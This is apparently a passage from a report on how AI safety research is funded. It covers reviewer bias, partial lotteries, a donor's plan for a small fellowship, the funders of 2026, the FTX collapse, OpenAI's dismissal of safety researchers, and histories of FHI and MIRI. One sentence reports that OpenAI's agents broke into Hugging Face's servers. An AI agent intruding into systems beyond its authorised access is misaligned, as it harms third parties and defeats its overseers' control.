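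Neither analysis can show what reviewers missed, because both left out rejected applications. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected, to find out whether a lone enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the rest of the panel doesn't. Some funders think so, and a Danish foundation gives each reviewer in one programme a "golden ticket" that can guarantee funding for one proposal.

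Wang ranked a conference's rejected papers in several ways and checked how often other researchers later cited the top papers in each ranking. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing those with the best average scores would have added papers that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than choosing those with one unusually keen reviewer. The papers with one keen reviewer did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

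This is decent evidence against trusting one high score, but a reviewer gives up nothing by scoring a proposal highly, while someone with a single golden ticket has to choose which proposal deserves it. Evidence on people who make that kind of choice is more favourable. NIH staff occasionally funded applications with very poor scores, and these did better than expected from their scores. Wang also describes research on ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, with no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance.

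### Unusual ideas and harsh experts

Even good reviewers may be biased against the work that unconstrained funding is meant to encourage. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a test for this bias in a grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned short proposals, from a pool of 150, on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A proposal counted as novel if it combined subject terms that no earlier paper in a large medical database had combined.

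Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. Overall, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by about 2.7 points. But that estimate comes only from proposals by the university's own staff, and it depends on many adjustments for topic, author and presentation. Without those adjustments, the drop was 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse.

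Zhuang and Acuna give some reason to doubt that they were. The unusual grants in their data drew more citations than other grants and produced about as many papers. Reviewers may have held unusual proposals to a higher standard, so that only very good ones got through, but unusual topics may also attract more citations.

The medical school's experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise, because it assigned proposals to reviewers at random. Researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, probably because specialists see more of the flaws. The gap between the closest and most distant reviewers was about one point. A funder who asks specialists about one candidate and outsiders about another should therefore not compare the two sets of scores directly.

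Funding people instead of projects means no panel has to approve a strange plan. But it may not remove the bias against unusual research, since the European Research Council's panels were less likely to fund applicants whose earlier papers had been unusual.

### How early luck lasts

A funder who judges people will look at what they have already won. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested how much an early win matters on its own. They followed recent PhDs who had applied for a €250,000 Dutch grant and compared those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, so luck had largely decided who won.

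| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the winners had also raised about €180,000 more than the losers, not counting the first grant. Yet Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant had increased the winners' publications or citations.

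Losers fell behind partly because they stopped applying. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, 44% of the winners and 25% of the losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, the share winning a grant would have been

0.59 × 0.25 ≈ 15%

instead of 10%. That accounts for about five of the 16 points between the groups. The rest could come from panels that were impressed by the first grant, or from winners who had more time to write a good second proposal.

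The Dutch gap may be unusually large. A later study of 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America found that 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers received later funding. It attributed the advantage mainly to winners applying more often.

Still, a funder who treats an earlier award as proof of talent will sometimes be rewarding luck, and the next funder will then see two awards. The danger is greater when there is no project to judge, because the candidate's record counts for more. It may be greater still in AI safety, which has few grantmakers. A funder can limit the damage by reading the candidate's work and ignoring the list of awards, or by encouraging people who narrowly missed out to apply again.

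### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't rank the best applications, they could identify them as a group and let a lottery choose among them. Fang and Casadevall (2016) propose this in *Research Funding* and expect it to reduce bias and spread money more evenly by seniority, race and gender. A lottery would make an award weaker evidence of merit, so later panels would have less reason to be impressed by it. It would also give the funder a fair comparison group of people who passed the review but lost the draw.

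Most such lotteries set a minimum standard and draw at random from everything above it, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, among others, have used this method. However, it can select an application that barely meets the standard over one that is clearly better. A funder can avoid this by funding the few outstanding applications directly and drawing lots only among the next group, which would fit what the NIH scores can and cannot predict.

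The British Academy has been trialling a lottery for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the review and enter the draw. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

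But their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. Their share of awards was 85% of their share of applications before the change and 89% after it, so the lottery mostly changed who applied. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know whether the research is better or worse.

A German programme held a lottery first and reviewed only the applications that won. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) also estimated that this lowered costs. This approach would suit a funder with far too many applications to read, but a brilliant candidate could lose the lottery before anyone had looked at their work.

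### A donor looks for three people

*Alignment Fellowship*, the proposal to pay about three people for two years each, shows how these problems look to a single donor. The donor posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post opens with a complaint by the blogger Zvi that applicants worry constantly about making their work legible, meaning easy for an outsider to understand and judge. The best candidates would care about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival but spend much of their time on other work because they need the money. The donor asked readers how to choose among candidates, and they suggested several methods.

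The donor proposed giving every member of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, one vote that they could pass to someone else. Anyone could nominate anyone, and the top three would get the money. Several commenters in *Alignment Fellowship* objected that candidates would spend their time promoting themselves instead of writing applications. The forum might also attract people who only wanted the money, and a good researcher may be a poor judge of who else will do good research.

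**A network of trust.** One commenter wanted to start with a few respected researchers who disagree with each other, ask whose judgement they trust, and then ask those people the same question. Each person's ratings would count in proportion to how much others trusted them:

weight of a person = sum over raters of (rater's weight × share of the rater's trust given to that person)

A computer would repeat the calculation until the weights stopped changing. Suppose a highly trusted researcher with a weight of 0.7 gives half of their trust to a newcomer, who gets 0.35. Four other people with weights of 0.075 each give all their trust to a popular blogger, who gets 0.30. The newcomer ranks higher, even though the blogger would win a vote by four to one.

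The commenter admitted that the choice of starting researchers matters a great deal, so the donor would still have to decide whom to trust. Filling in the ratings would also take effort, and the commenter was not sure the result would be much better than asking the forum. The donor liked the idea anyway, and thought the prospect of directing grant money might persuade people to fill in the ratings.

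**Secret nominators.** Another commenter suggested choosing about ten wise and independent people who did not want the money. Each would nominate one candidate per place without knowing who the other nominators were. With three places, that would produce up to 30 names, and the donor would invite six to nine of them to interview or submit a full application. This resembles the MacArthur Foundation's system and makes lobbying difficult. The donor replied that it would still mean deferring mostly to consensus, and that the final choice could only be a "vibe-check".

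A **prediction market** would let people bet on which proposals a busy expert, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky or John Wentworth, would find most promising. The donor would fund the market's favourites unless the expert vetoed them. This would save the expert from reading thousands of proposals. But as another commenter pointed out, the donor would be funding a simulation of that expert, and anyone who explored the expert's blind spots would do badly in the market. The market also requires proposals, or at least something about each candidate for people to bet on.

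The donor could give a trusted person a budget and let them choose the recipients, which is called regranting. A commenter recommended copying AISTOF, a fund in which a donor chose a venture capitalist, specified what kind of recipient to look for, and then mostly asked for regular reports. The objection was that widely respected people probably already direct most of the field's money, so giving them more may add little variety. Choosing someone less well known would avoid this problem, but the donor would have to recognise a good candidate.

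The donor could instead pick people whose work seemed good, but did not feel able to judge candidates. Someone who follows the field closely can find people who would never write a strong application. One commenter said a personal search like this led to a $12,000 grant that supported the "glitch token" finding.

The trusted agent looks like the best choice for a donor in that position, with secret nominators a close second. Both rely on people who have seen candidates work, as the Duke of Buccleuch had with Adam Smith, and avoid making researchers campaign for support. The NIH and ARPA-E evidence also suggests that individuals can use discretion well when they are accountable for their choices, though in those cases they could read proposals and reviews.

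### What regranters add and miss

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes how one regranter chooses whom to fund. The regranter, who plans to make mostly grants of under $50,000, prefers people seen doing good work to people with good applications, and usually has at least a short call before funding anyone. The regranter will consider friends but not partners. The regranter is also keen to fund very capable people who don't yet know what to work on, but admits that they are hard to identify without a personal connection or proof that they have excelled elsewhere.

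The same regranter mostly excludes tests of what AI systems can do, work on interpreting them, and methods for controlling untrustworthy ones, which rules out a large part of the field. A recipient may be free to change direction, but the regranter has picked someone who is unlikely to choose those subjects. A donor who wants to support a variety of research would need several regranters who disagree about what to fund.

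Regranters also have to decide how much weight to give other funders' rejections. This regranter gives them little, because large funders, in this regranter's view, often pass over excellent cheap opportunities. A commenter warned that ignoring rejections leads to overrating the people whom others turned down, but that deferring to them too much means counting the same mistaken opinion several times.

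Suppose 30% of candidates are good, and each grantmaker approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the others. The chance that a candidate is good would then be:

| What the regranter knows | Chance that the candidate is good |
|---|---|
| Own approval only | 50% |
| Own approval, and one other grantmaker's rejection | 30% |
| Own approval, and two independent rejections | 16% |

If the second grantmaker copied the first, the right figure is still 30%. If nobody else has looked at the candidate, it remains 50%, so a regranter has good reason to look for people who have never applied for anything.

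### Three people or ten

The donor mentioned the Thiel Fellowship's $200,000 and asked whether that was too much for two years. One commenter thought that $75,000 a year would provide most of the benefit. The same commenter saw value in a minimal safety net of $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years, for careful people who live outside expensive cities. A budget of $600,000 would pay for any of these:

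| Plan | Pay per year | Length | Cost per person | People | Total years of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fellowship | $100,000 | 2 years | $200,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Modest salary | $75,000 | 2 years | $150,000 | 4 | 8 |
| Safety net | $20,000–25,000 | 3 years | $60,000–75,000 | 8–10 | 24–30 |

The best plan depends on how well the donor can choose. Suppose a skilled donor can find three people who each have a 20% chance of a major result in two years of full-time work, and that everyone else on the list has a 5% chance. An unskilled donor picks people with an 8% chance on average. Suppose also that the safety net lets people work half-time for three years, which gives them three quarters as much research time and so three quarters of the chance. The chance of at least one major result is then:

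| Plan | Skilled donor | Unskilled donor |
|---|---|---|
| Three large fellowships | 49% | 22% |
| Four modest salaries | 51% | 28% |
| Eight safety nets | 49% | 39% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a donor who can only do a "vibe-check" should spread the money. A donor who can recognise the best three people loses almost nothing by concentrating the money on them. But if the safety net freed only a quarter of each person's time, the unskilled donor's chance from spreading the money would fall to about 22%, no better than with three large fellowships.

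The safety net suits people who already live cheaply or have part-time work they can keep. It would do little for an engineer with a family and a mortgage, who may be the sort of person the donor had in mind. The large fellowship makes sense for a few such people if the donor has strong evidence about them and they would turn down a smaller salary. Otherwise $75,000 is probably the better salary, because it pays for a fourth person and is still enough for many people to work full-time.

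The donor can offer different people different amounts. Commenters in *Alignment Fellowship* suggested asking candidates what they earn now, or how much money they would need in order to work without distraction. Funding two people at $75,000 a year for two years and four people at $25,000 a year for three years would also cost $600,000 in total.

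## Who pays for AI safety research in 2026

A donor with $600,000 is a small funder in AI safety. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety research, security and bringing people into the field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the earlier totals as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. (Other estimates for 2025 are $400 million or more, possibly because they include policy work.)

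The sums for the philanthropic funds below come mostly from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 that relies partly on guesswork. The terms are typical, but individual grants differ.

| Source | Money in 2026 | Who picks the problem | How long it lasts | What the recipient owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own teams | Unpublished | Employer | Until either side ends it | Work for a manager |
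| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Applicant or grantmaker proposes, funder approves | Two or three years for some recent large grants | Check-ins, sometimes milestones |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Recipient organisation | Usually one round at a time | A new application for more |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million | Applicant proposes, fund approves | Usually up to a year | A new application for more |
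| Manifund | About $6 million | Applicant proposes, regranter or donor approves | Usually short | A public record of the project |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million over its life so far | Applicant proposes, expert panel approves | Fixed term | Progress on an agreed plan |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million to start | Institute sets the aim | A semester | Taking part, sharing results quickly |

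The bulletin's estimates for all philanthropic funders total about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. The Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and BlueDot Impact, which concentrate on individuals and new projects, account for about $13 million, or 0.7%.

### AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many of the field's researchers, but they rarely say what their safety teams cost, so the $1.8 billion leaves out a large part of the field. Their researchers have steady salaries and access to the newest models and a lot of computing power, which a grant can seldom buy. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, outsiders often struggle to do research that needs both.

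In return, the employer picks the problem. OpenAI puts much of its internal effort into alignment methods that can keep pace as its models improve, and wants much safety work done alongside model development. It also concedes that companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that some conceptual or speculative ideas will not fit any one organisation's plans. An employee with such an idea would need a manager's permission to spend years on it.

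### Coefficient Giving and Project Tailwind

The bulletin counts 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Its largest grants have grown much bigger since then. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is 800 times the largest grant the Long-Term Future Fund makes. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

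These grants give organisations roughly the security that Ryan Carey wanted for individuals. Employees benefit too, but their leaders decide how much freedom to pass on. Funders may limit the leaders' freedom too. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people considering grantmaking as a career, explains that a grantmaker may offer unrestricted money, pay for only part of the work, promise more if the grantee reaches certain milestones, or offer to fund the team for a different project. Some grantees talk to their grantmaker once a year and others every two weeks.

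Coefficient Giving's newest programme, Project Tailwind, is a call for people to start AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to develop an idea and a team | $200,000–2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed, to launch an organisation | $2–20 million | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not fixed |

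Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes its purpose as finding founders for the institutions that AI safety lacks. Founders can pitch their own ideas as long as the work directly addresses catastrophic risks from AI. An individual can get a pre-seed grant without a legal entity and, if things are going well, apply for the next stage after three months. These terms are fairly open by the standards of large funders, but they are for people who want to build something. Someone who wanted to spend three years alone on a theoretical problem would probably need less money than a typical Tailwind grant provides, and certainly more time than a pre-seed grant allows.

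### Smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it made 89 grants worth $35 million, an average of about $390,000. Several recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software combines their estimates into a proposed split. One enthusiastic recommender can get an organisation funded even if the others would have passed it over. Most of the grants are general support, so the recipient chooses the work. But applicants can read Tallinn's published priorities, which include off-switches and speed limits for AI. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with about $20 million, plans to use the same process four times a year and make applying less work.

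The Long-Term Future Fund comes closest to funding the people the donor in *Alignment Fellowship* had in mind. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It has paid out more in the past, but it is now in transition, has about one full-time staff member, and may pay late.

Other small funders compete on speed. Manifund, whose regranters make their own decisions, can pay within days. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses, began making fast grants in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million. In July a platform called grantmaking.ai offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project from a $1 million round, according to *Open Thread 441*. Grants of this size are good for trying out an idea but too small for long projects, since $50,000 would pay many researchers for less than a year.

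MATS (2026), a programme that has trained more than 630 AI safety researchers, has a new residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious agenda for reducing catastrophic risk. It may be one of the better options for someone who needs more than a year of support and doesn't want to run an organisation.

The share of this money that reaches individuals is hard to establish. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, but these leave out private grants, and a grant recorded as going to a training programme may end up as stipends for dozens of people. The 0.7% above is therefore a poor estimate of individuals' share, but better evidence of how little money is held by funders that mainly assess individuals and small projects.

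### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million and reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The round funded 60 projects, at most 7.5% of applications. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and they average at most £450,000 if the fund totals £27 million.

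Applicants choose their problem, but they have to explain how they will tackle it and why that would help. Reviewers judged every proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how readily people could act on the results, and the team. They shortlisted 101 proposals, and those applicants worked with institute staff on their plans and budgets before a second review. The winning proposals cover subjects from the economics of incentives to cognitive science, so the money has not been limited to one school of thought. But someone who could not yet describe a feasible plan would have struggled at the first stage.

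Some public money goes to very abstract work. Dovetail (2026), a small group that studies the mathematics of goal-directed agents, advertised ten-week fellowships funded by a grant from the British agency ARIA and open to undergraduates through postdocs. The funding required fellows to live in the UK, and any extension depended on finding more money.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a non-profit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He had won a Fields Medal in July and at first planned to work on safety at OpenAI. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman instead founded the institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsimerman's move into AI safety is an example of the shift to distant subjects that Borjas and Doran found among medallists.

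Twelve days after its first conversation with Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million. A decision that fast must have depended heavily on trust in Tsimerman, as patronage does, although the money is for an institute with a stated purpose.

Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build the most advanced models. The first full semester starts in January 2027. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will run seminars and working groups like a university mathematics department but will not belong to a larger institution. Members will publish through lecture notes or blogs when peer review would be too slow, and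 Tsimerman says the institute has no interest in credit.

These terms resemble those of the early Institute for Advanced Study, but they have a much narrower purpose and offer far less time. A semester is a short time to learn a new field, let alone change it. It suits tenured professors better, since their salaries would let them keep working on a new problem after they go home. Younger theorists without permanent jobs would need another funder by the summer, and the institute itself is still looking for more donors.

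### Too few people to read applications

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks the field has plenty of money and too few people to give it away. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he made the estimate in 20 minutes and has low confidence in it. Some proposals he saw were plausibly good enough but waited too long or failed because nobody had time to evaluate them.

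If 45 grantmakers must direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $22 million. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other tasks, such as advising grantees. A grantmaker who did the same would have roughly 1,200 working hours a year for grants. The table shows what one grantmaker could do in that time, using invented figures for the length of each review.

| Kind of grant | Hours per review | Grants a year | Money moved |
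|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to an individual, full review | 40 | 30 | $3 million |
| $100,000 to an individual, quick review | 4 | 300 | $30 million |
| $2 million to an organisation | 60 | 20 | $40 million |

A funder that reviews individuals carefully will fall far short of $22 million per grantmaker. To get closer, it can make bigger grants, spend less time on each one, or pay an organisation to choose the individuals. Coefficient Giving has done all three to some degree. Most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It also supports MATS, which selects and trains researchers. Project Tailwind does not promise to answer every applicant.

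More grantmakers would not remove all the pressure, because spending $1 billion on grants of $100,000 would require 10,000 suitable people, about 16 times as many as MATS has ever trained. But a much smaller effort would make a large difference to individuals. Three hundred grants of that size would cost $30 million, a small fraction of Coefficient Giving's budget. One grantmaker could handle them in a year with quick reviews, or ten could with full reviews.

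Most of the people who describe this shortage have a stake in it. Hazell was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when it was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff numbers had limited his team too much. But when the team looked for grants it had been missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to fund. That search, made before the recent growth, suggests the field may also have lacked good proposals, though it would have missed people who had an idea but no polished plan.

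### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one of its largest funders. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets to make grants themselves, and committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September. In November FTX could not return its customers' deposits and filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

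Grantees who were still waiting for their money lost it, and some had already made plans or hired staff. Those who had been paid did not know if they could keep the money, because American bankruptcy law lets creditors recover some of the payments a company made before it failed. Effective Ventures, which ran several effective altruism charities, later agreed to return about $27 million. Many small grantees never faced a claim, but they could not know that in November 2022, so spending the money was a risk.

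FTX's collapse also affected people who had never applied to it for funding. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in AI safety and related areas while it decided how much stricter to be, since far more applicants would compete for its money.

The Future Fund had offered much of what critics of ordinary grants want, including quick decisions and trust in individuals. Longer grants would not have protected its grantees, because a five-year promise from FTX would have failed along with the one-year promises. Even payment in advance, which protected the Institute for Advanced Study from later changes in its founders' wealth, was not fully safe, because the donor might have been giving away other people's money. A second funder would have helped, but only one other of comparable size existed in 2022.

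### Donations that depend on AI shares

The next large donors will probably be shareholders in AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers giving to every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, more than the bulletin's total for 2026. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's wider estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

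Anthropic went public at $83 a share on 19 November 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The price reached $115.10 that day, fell to $73.85 on 25 November, and hit a record $122.18 on 3 December, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion. OpenAI hopes to list in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

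If an Anthropic employee had promised a charity one million shares, the gift would have been worth $74 million on 25 November and $122 million eight days later. The charity could not sensibly rely on the gift to hire people until it had sold the shares, and employees of newly listed companies often have to wait months before selling or donating any. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that leaves open when the money will arrive and how much of it will go to AI safety.

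Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. This claim seems overstated for now, because Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. But the existing funders do have some ties to AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, its named investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences, and the foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures. All four are behind funders in the bulletin.

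This dependence would matter less if AI shares fell only when AI became less dangerous. If shares collapsed because progress stalled, safety researchers might have less money and less urgent work. But shares can also fall because interest rates rise or a competitor cuts its prices, which would leave the risks unchanged. A safety finding that frightens investors could also reduce the wealth of the people who fund such research. Funders can limit the problem by selling shares early.

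### Company money and independence

AI companies also fund outside researchers directly. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is 21% of the fund. The Alignment Project also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, government bodies and philanthropies as backers.

OpenAI says that its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed the project to fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. The money would pay for about 12 projects at £450,000 each, and OpenAI did not choose which ones. This is a good safeguard, but it is weaker for later rounds, when the organisers may want OpenAI to give again and applicants will know who the backers are. A researcher planning to criticise OpenAI might then hesitate to apply, even if nobody at the company would ever see the application.

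Personal ties may matter as much as money in such a small field. The expert advisers who guide the project's research focus include Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won one of the 60 grants. Neither tie shows that anyone received special treatment, and it would be hard to find experts with no connections to companies or applicants. But such ties mean that leaving the selection to others cannot guarantee complete independence from a donor.

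Researchers on a company's payroll are more exposed. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) gives both accounts.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it calls a breach of trust. It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a longer statement in which the company adds that it tolerates honest mistakes and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public.

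Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak says the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor, and the researchers write in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

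OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing something that helped safety. Every company needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher who ignored them could do harm. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty in a case that involved outside scrutiny of its own mistakes. A researcher with independent funding could have spoken to METR without risking an OpenAI salary, but probably would not have known much that METR needed to hear.

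## What freely funded AI safety researchers have produced

Before AI companies had safety teams, most people working on the risks of advanced AI depended on private donors, some of whom asked for very little in return. The table lists six cases.

| Case | Money | Freedom | Length | Output and influence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | About £4.4 million by 2016, then larger grants | Wide, within Oxford's rules | 2005–2024 | *Superintelligence*, early work on AI governance | Oxford closed it |
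| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | About $7.4 million spent in 2020 | Nearly complete | Since 2000 | Theory with few users, a bestselling warning | Continues, with less research |
| John Wentworth | $35,000 | A project of his own choosing | One grant, 2021 | Theory of abstraction, mentoring | Still active |
| Glitch tokens | $12,000 | Money for training | About a year | A widely read finding about language models | Grant ran out |
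| Steven Byrnes | Not public | Broad | Since 2022 | Theory of brain-like AI | Continues |
| Zvi | Not public | Complete, by Zvi's account | No fixed end | A blog, up to five posts a week | Continues |

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project on large questions about humanity's prospects. Its staff studied human enhancement, extinction, alien life and AI, and dropped topics when others seemed more useful. The fullest account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked there from the early years and warns that his history is not unbiased.

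The main funding sources Sandberg lists for 2005 to 2016 provided about £4.4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. More than half came from the benefactor James Martin, through the school he had founded at Oxford. Another fifth came from the reinsurer Amlin for work on the models insurers use to predict catastrophes.

FHI was less free in this period than its reputation suggests. It began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. A European Union grant on human enhancement also required set reports. They wrote these while keeping some time for the questions they cared about more, much as Mario Capecchi did with his NIH money. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this output may have served the grants more than the institute's aims.

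Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best evidence that freedom mattered. In 2009 he began a book on existential risks, meaning events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI kept growing, so he turned it into a separate book. He couldn't have done this if a funder had held him to the original outline. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, became a bestseller and did a great deal to start public debate about dangerous AI.

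But Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s and might well have written the book in an ordinary philosophy post. FHI's effect is easier to see in the people it hired. It took on Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when hardly anyone else offered such jobs. In 2017 it started a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team and is now an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

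In 2018, after *Superintelligence*, Open Philanthropy gave FHI its largest grant, £13.3 million. This was three times the total for 2005 to 2016, and a large part of it went unspent. The philosophy faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

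Bostrom's donors had given him freedom, but his host could take it away. Sandberg blames the faculty's rigid rules, though the faculty would probably give a different account. He also admits that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how colleagues would take its messages and outgrew its informal structure.

FHI's staff had much less security than professors. Their contracts lasted two or three years, and only about 30% of staff were offered an extension. Sandberg defends the short contracts because they let FHI take chances on unusual people at a university that can hardly ever dismiss anyone. But he also concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a lot of money. Those views are compatible if the institute has long-term funding and newcomers start with a trial, which is closer to the Howard Hughes model than to tenure.

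### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, could change direction without asking a university. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe, a change few project grants would have allowed.

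From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Standard theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, separate from the game and able to affect it only through a controller. But a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and could change its own hardware. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* picks out two attempts to deal with such problems. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames let the boundary between agent and environment depend on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how an agent can reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities it can consider.

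These theories have a small, committed readership, and there is no public sign that AI companies use them to train models. *Corrigibility*, an earlier paper published in 2015 by MIRI researchers and Armstrong, had wider influence. It discusses how to build a system that would let people correct it or switch it off, and its title is now a standard term in the field.

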